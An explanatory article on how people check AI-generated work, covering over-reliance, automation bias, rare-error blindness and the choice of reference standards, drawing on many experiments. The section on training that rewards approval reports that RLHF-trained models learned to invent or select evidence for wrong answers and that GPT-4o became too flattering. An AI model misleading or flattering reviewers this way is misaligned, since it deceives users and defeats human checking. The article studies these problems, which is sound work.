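# Checking AI-generated work: over-reliance, reference standards and reviewer training

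## What checking an AI output means

People use AI systems to write reports, answer questions, fill in tables and write programs, and someone then has to decide whether the output is fit to use. That person is the reviewer, whatever their job title. Checking an output means comparing it with a reference standard, which is a source, test or procedure that is independent of the output and settles whether it is correct.

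Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a short brief on a company, based on the annual reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One sentence in the brief states that the share of revenue from the company's main region rose from 65% in 2022 to 70% in 2023. A reviewer who reads only the brief would find nothing wrong, because the sentence is grammatical, the figures are plausible, and a modest rise fits the rest of the paragraph. The error shows up when the reviewer opens the filings, which give 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. The system swapped the two figures and so reported a decline as growth. This error comes from a real test in *Fin-RATE*, in which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions about SEC filings to 17 language models and worked through this answer as one of three typical failures.

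A reviewer who reads an AI output for sense can find contradictions, garbled sentences and figures that are off by a factor of a thousand, but not an error that is consistent with the rest of the text, because the information that would expose it is in another document.

### Four outcomes and two rates

To check a brief, a reviewer treats it as a collection of claims. A claim is the smallest part that can be true or false by itself. Each claim is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or flags it, so there are four possible outcomes.

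| | The claim is wrong | The claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Caught error | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Escaped error (over-reliance) | Correct acceptance |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting an AI output that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting one that is right. Both terms describe what a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, since a reviewer may distrust a system and still accept its output for lack of time. An escaped error is one that over-reliance leaves in the document after the review.

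Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags. In most real documents, the false alarm rate has a much larger denominator because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones.

Suppose the brief contains 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. One reviewer accepts every claim. Another looks claims up, catches 7 of the 10 errors and wrongly flags 10 correct claims, perhaps by misreading a table in thousands as one in millions.

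| | Accepts everything | Looks claims up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct claims flagged | 0 of 190 | 10 of 190 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 5.3% |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 3 |
| Right decisions | 190 of 200 | 187 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93.5% |

The useless review has the higher overall accuracy because that measure treats an escaped error and a false alarm as equally bad. The second reviewer let seven fewer errors escape but raised ten more false alarms, so the second review is better if an escaped error does more than 10/7, or about 1.4, times as much harm as a false alarm. In a brief that will guide an investment, the ratio is probably far higher. A false alarm usually leads to a second look at the filing. It does more harm if the reviewer "corrects" a figure that was right, since the document then contains an error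 that the AI system never made.

Accuracy becomes a more misleading measure of a reviewer as AI systems improve. If only 2 of 200 claims are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything is 99% accurate, while one who catches both errors but raises three false alarms is 98.5% accurate. Raees and Papangelis similarly observe that people in experiments who follow every suggestion from an accurate system score well without showing that they can tell good advice from bad. The catch rate can also mislead, since a reviewer who flags all 200 claims reaches 100%. Judging a review therefore requires both rates and the number of errors in the output.

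Published figures for over-reliance are not always comparable, because some researchers use a narrower definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first gives the right answer, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. That definition suits experiments in which people answer before the AI does, but it fits document review badly. The reviewer of the brief had no prior opinion about regional revenue, so accepting the swapped percentages would not count as over-reliance.

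### What can be wrong with an output

Researchers have classified AI errors in several ways, some with dozens of categories. Seven types account for most of the errors a document reviewer sees.

- *Fabrication*: the output refers to something that does not exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. A year later Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, covered a similar accusation, this time of as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.
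- *Misreported source*: the source exists, but its content is not what the output attributes to it. In another of the failures that Jiang and colleagues analysed, a model comparing two companies credited one of them, Cadiz, with the other's improvement in liquidity. Cadiz's own cash position had deteriorated.
- *Wrong number*: Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists question an AI system about papers they had written themselves. One answer put the differences between sets of test results at under 2% in one comparison and up to 16% in another, where the range in the paper was 1% to 14%.
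- *Invalid inference*: the facts are right and the conclusion does not follow from them. The brief might correctly report that revenue rose and debt fell, and conclude that the company repaid its debt out of revenue, when it had in fact issued new shares. The error classification in *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for answering questions about SEC filings, has a category for such extrapolation beyond what the documents justify.
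- *Outdated fact*: the claim was correct once. A profit figure from last year's filing may be an exact copy and still be wrong today, if the company has since restated it. *FinSAgent* has a separate category for data from the wrong fiscal period.
- *Omission*: something that belongs in the output is missing. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes an audit of AI systems that extracted loan covenants, the conditions a borrower must keep to, from company filings. Most of the errors were omissions. In 220 sampled filings, all four models had recorded no covenant threshold; language-model readings of the full filings found one in 16 of them. All 16 misses went back to a single rule in the software that the four models shared, so their agreement was no evidence that the threshold was absent.
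- *Answering a different question*: a scientist in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and uses, nearly all of it true. With filings, Jiang and colleagues found that models often met a question about a trend with a summary of each year. Misread intent of this kind made up 35% of the errors on questions spanning several years, though the models date from 2025 and current ones may do better.

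Different types of error require different checks. Looking up each claim in the brief exposes fabrications, misreported sources and wrong numbers, but not omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to look up. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the filing and ask what the brief should contain. To notice that an answer addresses the wrong question, the reviewer has to go back to the request. An outdated figure passes if the reviewer compares it with the same outdated filing.

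Expertise alone does not close these gaps. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, comment aloud as they read an AI system's answers about their own papers. All ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper. Only one noticed invented citation details, and that was because the scientist's own name was wrong. The researchers then gave all ten a list of specific questions to ask about each answer. Eight more people reported invented citation details according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. The list always came after the free reading, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The answers came from a small open-source model, so its error rate is weak evidence about today's systems. The findings about what readers overlooked are more likely to apply, because these readers could hardly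 have known the source material better.

### Automation bias

Concern about people deferring to machines is older than generative AI. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots and students working with automated decision aids, and used the name "automation bias" for what they saw: people let the automated suggestion stand in for their own search for evidence and their own weighing of it. They distinguished two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is following wrong advice without verifying it, or in spite of contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to mention it. (An omission in the list above is a gap in the output. An omission error is the human failure to notice a problem that the system left out.)

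Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In a simplified flight simulation, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. She told them the aid could fail but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

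Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on their screens. Of these students, 23% followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, its users responded correctly about 83 times and the others about 72 times. Subtracting these from the totals gives the aided students fewer than 6 correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, and the unaided students nearly 12. As in the worked example, ordinary cases dominate the total and hide how badly the aided group did on the cases where checking mattered. The students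 underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, but still followed its wrong instructions. They were taking part for course credit and had little to lose, so the effect may not be the same size among professionals.

Professional settings show the same pattern, however. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that automation bias produces both kinds of error, in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Their explanation centers on attention; a later section covers the psychological causes. In a later experiment on drug prescribing, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants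 missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no such software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only when the task was simple and the experimenters interrupted it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) are more cautious in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. They divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and specifying an action. Generative AI can take over all four at once, which for a generated brief would mean finding the filings, extracting the figures, choosing a conclusion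 and drafting the recommendation. They argue that the classic effects come only from studies of trained operators in bounded domains, and that it is an open question whether the effects persist, intensify or change outside those limits. Skitka's undergraduates had little training, just verbal instructions and two five-minute practice runs, but they did work in a bounded domain, with three kinds of event and a handful of buttons.

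Ibrahim and colleagues identify further differences. Unlike an alarm, which is right or wrong as a whole and which the operator either obeys or ignores, a generated text can be right in one clause and wrong in the next, and a user may adopt its framing while rejecting its figures. In a long exchange there may be no single moment of acceptance, because the user asks, amends and asks again. The prose is fluent and often confident whether or not the content is correct. Because the same system handles many kinds of task, good experience with one is a poor guide to the next. The researchers concede that documented harm from over-reliance on language models is still largely limited to isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable measures.

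The two cases also differ in where the reference standard is. Skitka's students had theirs on the screen near the aid, and she had told them that the standard was always right. The reviewer of the brief has to obtain the filings, check that they are the current versions, and find the right line for the right year, up to 200 times.

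## Why plausible output is accepted as correct

A reviewer who has 200 claims to look up and little time will skip some. The section on deciding how much to check discusses this trade-off. But people also accept wrong answers when checking would take seconds, as Skitka's students did even though they could see the gauges.

The explanations for why people accept plausible output as correct have uneven support. Experiments show directly that a ready-made answer displaces the one a person would have reached alone and raises their confidence, and that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The evidence is mixed on whether people defer to AI because it is AI. It is plausible that people take fluent, detailed prose as a sign of correctness, but this is mostly inferred from experiments that tested something else.

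### A ready-made answer displaces a person's own

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether an AI assistant answered them correctly. Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

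The assistant was GPT-4o, which appeared in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer on some trials and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. Participants decided whether to consult it and typed their own final answers. The table gives the share of puzzles they solved. For the second experiment, the two AI columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

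| | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (the abstract says 15). Those averages include the trials in which people never opened the chat, almost half of the total. When people did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% figure should be read with caution because people chose when to ask and probably asked more often when they were stuck. The drop in accuracy does not have this problem because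 faulty answers were assigned to puzzles at random, so some people who would have solved a puzzle alone got it wrong because the assistant was there.

The time limit in the second experiment, with 485 people, cut accuracy in every column. It did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did on 72.3% of consulted trials with the limit and 74.6% without it. In a model that pooled all three experiments, time pressure raised the odds of following wrong advice rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, but the estimate is very imprecise (an odds ratio of 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88). Part of that effect came from people who rejected the advice and then gave another wrong answer.

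In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice on 42.3% of consulted trials, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed correct advice slightly more often, so people can become more selective. But they still scored nearly 19 points lower with the faulty assistant than when working alone, while the comparison group scored only about 12 points lower. Incentives and feedback improved people's reasoning with or without AI, but performance still differed greatly between good and bad advice. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a document reviewer rarely gets such feedback.

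Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny. Their data are consistent with that, but they recorded people's answers, not how people reached them. They counted anyone who followed a wrong AI answer as having surrendered, even though that person may have read the explanation closely and found it convincing. The person may also have had the same wrong intuition already, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong.

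The puzzles need no outside source, so participants could have checked every answer with a little arithmetic, and many did not. This is good evidence that having the means to check is not enough to make people do it. It is weaker evidence about professional review, because nobody had asked the participants to check anything. They were solving puzzles and could request help, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for errors, usually with some knowledge of the subject and some responsibility for the result. The researchers also chose wrong answers that people find attractive and supplied them about half the time. The 80% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many errors a financial analyst would let through. A trial of physicians trained in AI, described in the section on training, is closer to professional work.

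### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a claim is right can mark it as unverified. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

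The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, to rule out the defense that following it was sensible because it is usually right. They asked about small visual details in both well-known and obscure films, such as the color of a team's uniform or of a cartoon turtle, because a model trained mostly on online text is unlikely to have learned them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Because the questions were chosen this way, the experiments don't measure how often AI is wrong.

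The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with AI, "I don't know" fell from 44% of answers to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three results are in the paper it covers, but they come from different groups of people. The "I don't know" figures are from an experiment with 310 participants, who could call up one of three prerecorded wrong answers to each question. The accuracy figures pool several experiments and exclude participants who had money at stake. The confidence figures are average ratings on a 100-point scale from one experiment with 812 people.

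That last experiment measured all three outcomes, so it gives a more coherent picture. Among people with no money at stake, "I don't know" fell from 17% to 1% and correct answers from 28% to 10%. The remaining answers were wrong: 55% without AI and 89% with it. A little under half of the extra wrong answers replaced an admission of ignorance, and the rest replaced a correct answer. (The baseline for "I don't know" was lower here, perhaps because asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess.)

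Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for AI advice less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with AI available, compared with 41% without AI. AI reduced these answers just as strongly when its advice appeared automatically, as in many search engines. In that case, 1% declined to answer, against 35% without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on willingness to decline, but they found no sign of that.

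Participants answered trivia questions for small sums, and offering them an AI tool in a survey may have suggested that the tool could answer the questions. It is also unknown whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The result is still worrying for document review, because declining to answer carried no penalty and people stopped doing it anyway. A reviewer who cannot find the source for a claim in the company brief should record it as "not verified", but may be less likely to do so when a fluent sentence already supplies the answer.

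### Confidence rises whether or not the answer is right

Both research groups found that access to AI makes people more confident in their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

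People without AI declined more of the film questions and presumably gave those low confidence ratings, but this explains only a little of the jump from 30 to 76. Even if they had rated every declined question zero, their average confidence on the questions they did answer would have been about 36.

The experiments do not establish that confidence causes acceptance. A person may accept an answer because it feels certain, or feel certain because the matter now seems settled. Either way, a reviewer's confidence is a weak signal that a claim needs no check. It does carry some information, since in Shaw and Nave's third experiment each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct. But a reviewer who looks up only the claims that feel doubtful will tend to miss errors that the output has made them feel sure about.

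### Fluency and detail

In one film question, participants had to name the vehicle that the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Step 3.5 Flash answered that it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflects her practical and resourceful nature. She actually drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. The model year and the remark about her character make the answer look informed, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

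Such details carry some information when a person writes them. Someone who gives a car's model year has usually seen the car or looked it up, and someone who is guessing tends to hedge. A language model can produce the year as easily as the make. Carnegie Mellon psychologist Danny Oppenheimer makes a similar argument about tone in the university's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. He says people learn from childhood to read doubt in a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and because a chatbot gives few such cues, its users may be less skeptical than they should be.

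This is a reasonable account, but neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested it. To do so, they would have needed to give people the same wrong answer in fluent and clumsy versions, or with and without supporting detail. Every AI answer in their experiments was fluent. Marcoccia and colleagues list three explanations that their results cannot separate: people trust the AI, an available answer makes it feel less costly to commit to one, or fluency suppresses the feeling of doubt that would otherwise make them pause. The distinction matters in practice. If fluency is the problem, plainer output would help, and if availability is the problem, it would make no difference. (The section on what to show the reviewer covers experiments with explanations and citations.)

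### The AI label and the suggested answer

To test whether people go easier on an error because a machine made it, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only its supposed author. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered their own mark. The survey attributed the suggested mark to a colleague for some teachers and to an AI grading system for others.

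The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong, and teachers could correct it using an on-screen list that labelled each of the exercise's five parts as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who followed the list had a gap of 0.

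| Average gap, in points | Suggested mark from a colleague | Suggested mark from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 |

For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The raw averages in the table differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the AI label made no detectable difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A model that combined both versions found a significant difference between them. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than these results support.

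Goulas and colleagues suggest that the effect appeared only for harsh marks because teachers take severity as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, they attribute much of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is weak, partly because teachers rated the grader after entering their own mark, so those who had just let the grader's mark stand had a reason to rate the grader well. It also assumes that the AI label raised perceived ability, but the paper reports elsewhere that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The effect was statistically significant among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between the subgroups are uncertain.

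The label added a few tenths of a point to a gap that was already well over a point. The news site Silicon Canals noted that even teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark ended up about 1.4 points from an answer they could have read off the list. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little, but the experiment cannot confirm that because no group marked the exercise without a suggested mark. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for departing from the list. Several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they mark. A general tendency to mark generously would also bring marks closer to the fair 8 in the harsh version and push them further from the fair 2 in the lenient one.

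Other professionals have given AI less weight than it deserved. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish primary care physicians assessed written cases of possible urinary tract infection, first without and then with a test result. Some were told the result came from an AI prediction and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, the routine urine test. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

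A general tendency to trust AI more than people or instruments cannot explain all of these results. They might depend on whether people had an opinion of their own before they saw the AI's. The Danish physicians had already committed to an estimate. The teachers saw the suggested mark first, and many of the people who answered film questions had no idea of the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in older research on advice, people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view. No experiment described here varied the order, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, document reviewers are more likely to accept wrong output than people who form an opinion first, because reviewers usually first see a claim in the output they are checking.

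### Long runs of correct output

As AI systems improve, reviewers see fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that they will also catch a smaller share of those errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005, in research prompted by airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

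*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a leading explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Two thresholds change, so that observers demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. They do not become much worse at telling a target from its surroundings. False alarms usually fall as misses rise. Repeating the same response out of habit may add to the misses.

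Expertise does not remove the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital breast screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session, where half the images showed cancer.

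One kind of target can be far rarer than targets in general, and people may miss it more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI reports might likewise stay alert to wrong numbers, which turn up regularly, but stop expecting an invented source.

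Experimenters have found the effect in searches for a letter among other letters, but that is closer to looking for a shape than to reading. Sawyer and Hancock reported it in 2018 for an email task in which people had to notice rare malicious messages, but judging whole emails is still different from comparing a paragraph with its source. The laboratory miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a document reviewer would miss.

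Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments, including one on identifying abnormal blood cells, in which people became more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, but only if they were told after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as targets. Document reviewers get partial feedback, because they seldom hear about the errors they missed but do find out when a claim they suspected and looked up was correct. This would probably make them flag less, though that is a guess based on the search experiments and not a finding about reviewers.

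This doesn't make a more accurate AI system worse overall. If the 2005 miss rates did apply to a document of 200 claims, a reviewer would miss 7 errors when 100 claims were wrong, and fewer than one on average when 2 were. But the review contributes less when the system is more accurate, and adding reviewers may restore less of that contribution than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people who label data can develop the same bias when they all work with the same low rate of targets, so they miss the same ones.

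Long runs of correct output can also draw attention away from the task altogether. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to people shifting their attention to other work when an automated process seems to need little supervision. The search experiments do not capture this because their participants had nothing else to do.

### Training that rewards approval

The causes described so far concern the reader, but how developers train the models may also contribute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

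*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. The study asked people with limited time to judge outputs from models before and after RLHF, and compared their judgments with known correct answers. After training, the outputs were more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming tasks. On the questions about texts, the trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Of the findings here, this comes closest to showing that persuasive presentation itself causes acceptance, though training changed many features of the outputs at once.

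Those percentages describe models from 2024, and training has changed since. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and later said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers also now rely more on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. If the test is sound, a convincing wrong answer receives no reward. No program can check whether every claim in a company brief or a literature summary is right, so the reward for those still depends largely on the judgment of a person or another AI system, and either may approve an answer because it looks right.

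## Choosing what to check against

Without a reference standard, a reviewer can only judge how convincing an output is. People in medicine and software engineering had this problem long before generative AI, and they developed rules for choosing what to compare a result with.

### Reference standards in medicine, oracles in software

To measure the accuracy of a ten-minute swab test for strep throat, researchers take a second swab from each patient, let any bacteria grow in a laboratory for a day or two, and count how often the quick test agrees with this culture. Judging whether the quick test's results seem plausible would not show how accurate it is. The culture is the reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting such studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition,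 and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

Under the guideline, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and justify the choice if there were alternatives. They should also report whether they set the cut-off for a positive result in advance or while exploring the data. Researchers who choose the standard or the cut-off after seeing the data can pick whichever makes the new test look more accurate. Bossuyt and colleagues add that a test's measured accuracy can change with the definition of the reference standard. Likewise, if a company reports regional revenue both by customer location and by the subsidiary that made the sale, a percentage in the company brief can be right on one definition and wrong on the other.

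The best standard is often too slow or expensive for everyday use. *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature* makes this point about medicine, where it is the reason for wanting a quicker test. The same is true of checking AI outputs, since an analyst with time to read every filing in full would hardly need an AI-generated brief.

Software engineers know this difficulty as the test oracle problem. Testing a program involves comparing its output with the correct output, and engineers call a way of knowing the correct output an oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. People often write a program because they do not know the answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed ways around this in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). One is to write a second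 program independently and compare results. Another is to check properties that any correct answer must have. For example, a program that gives 1.3 as the sine of an angle must be wrong, because no sine exceeds 1. An answer of 0.3 would pass this check but could still be wrong.

### Six kinds of standard

| Standard | What it settles | What it leaves open | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
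| Authoritative record, such as a filing, a statute or the cited paper | Whether the output reports the record correctly | Whether the record is true and complete | Minutes per claim, given access | The record is out of date, withdrawn or narrower than it looks |
| Recomputation from raw data | Whether a figure follows from the data | Whether the data and the method are right | Often hours, plus the data and the skill | The reviewer reuses the output's own formula or assumptions |
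| Executable test | Whether a program gives the expected result on the inputs tried | Every other input | Little to run, more to write | The expected result is wrong, or the test is too weak to fail |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what someone intended | Computing time, plus an expert to read the statement | The statement is wrong or trivial |
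| Later observation | Whether a prediction came true | Whether there were good reasons for it | Waiting | The answer comes after the decision |
| Agreement among independent experts | What qualified people conclude | Whether they are all mistaken | Several experts' time | The experts share an assumption or influence one another |

Most document review relies on records, and a record may establish less than the reader assumes. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a website listed as "open". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that the label meant only that he was unaware of a solution. The model had found solutions in existing papers. Weil had used the website to check whether anyone had solved the problems,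 but it was a reliable record only of whether Bloom knew of a solution.

Reviewers can also recompute a figure from its underlying numbers instead of looking it up in the record. If a filing gives total revenue of $840 million and main-region revenue of $546 million, the reviewer can calculate the region's share as 65% without relying on the percentage in the brief or the filing's own summary. But if the reviewer takes the total from the brief, and that total wrongly includes a business the company has since sold, the recomputed share will also be wrong.

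An executable test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, passed the existing test suite, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. What the proof establishes still depends on how "correct" is defined. For instance, a proof that decompression always restores the original file would not show that the compressed file is any smaller.

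The natural way to check a forecast is against what later happens, but one outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. A reviewer needs many forecasts that gave a 70% chance, and the predicted events should happen in about 70% of them.

Expert agreement is the usual standard when nothing better exists, but experts can disagree, and the majority can be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers judged whether AI systems had translated textbook theorems correctly into a formal language, without knowing how automatic judges had graded the translations. On a random sample of 59 translations by one system, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, they agreed on only 70%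 to 75%, which is little more than they would by chance, because most of the 69 were wrong. The majority also passed two translations that a computer check later showed to be wrong, including one that left out a condition the theorem needed to be true.

### Requirements for a usable standard

The reviewer should name the standard before reading the output. Otherwise, the reviewer tends to take the standard from the output itself. If the brief cites a news article for the 70% figure, it is easy to open that article, find 70% and move on without opening the filing. One reason to expect this is that the Greek teachers stayed close to a suggested mark even with the correct answers on their screens, although that experiment did not test whether it matters when people choose their standard.

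The standard also has to be the right version, from the right date. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report the time between the new test and the reference standard, since a patient may recover or get worse in between. Documents can change too. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* covers a paper from May 2025 that collected hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it over doubts about its findings. A reviewer who checked an accurate summary against the paper itself would have found no errors. AI systems do not reliably warn users about retractions. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher, and his team asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. GPT-4o is now old, but a reviewer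 can check for a retraction in about a minute.

Reviewers need a standard that could show the output is wrong. Checking that a filing discusses revenue by region does not test the claim that one region's share rose, because the filing would discuss it either way. Similarly, a software test that runs a program without comparing the result with anything can't show that the result is wrong. Before reading a source, a reviewer can ask what they would have to find in it to reject the claim. If they can't think of anything, they need a different source.

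Finally, the standard must be independent of the system that produced the output. This is the requirement that people most easily break without noticing.

### When the output helps form the standard

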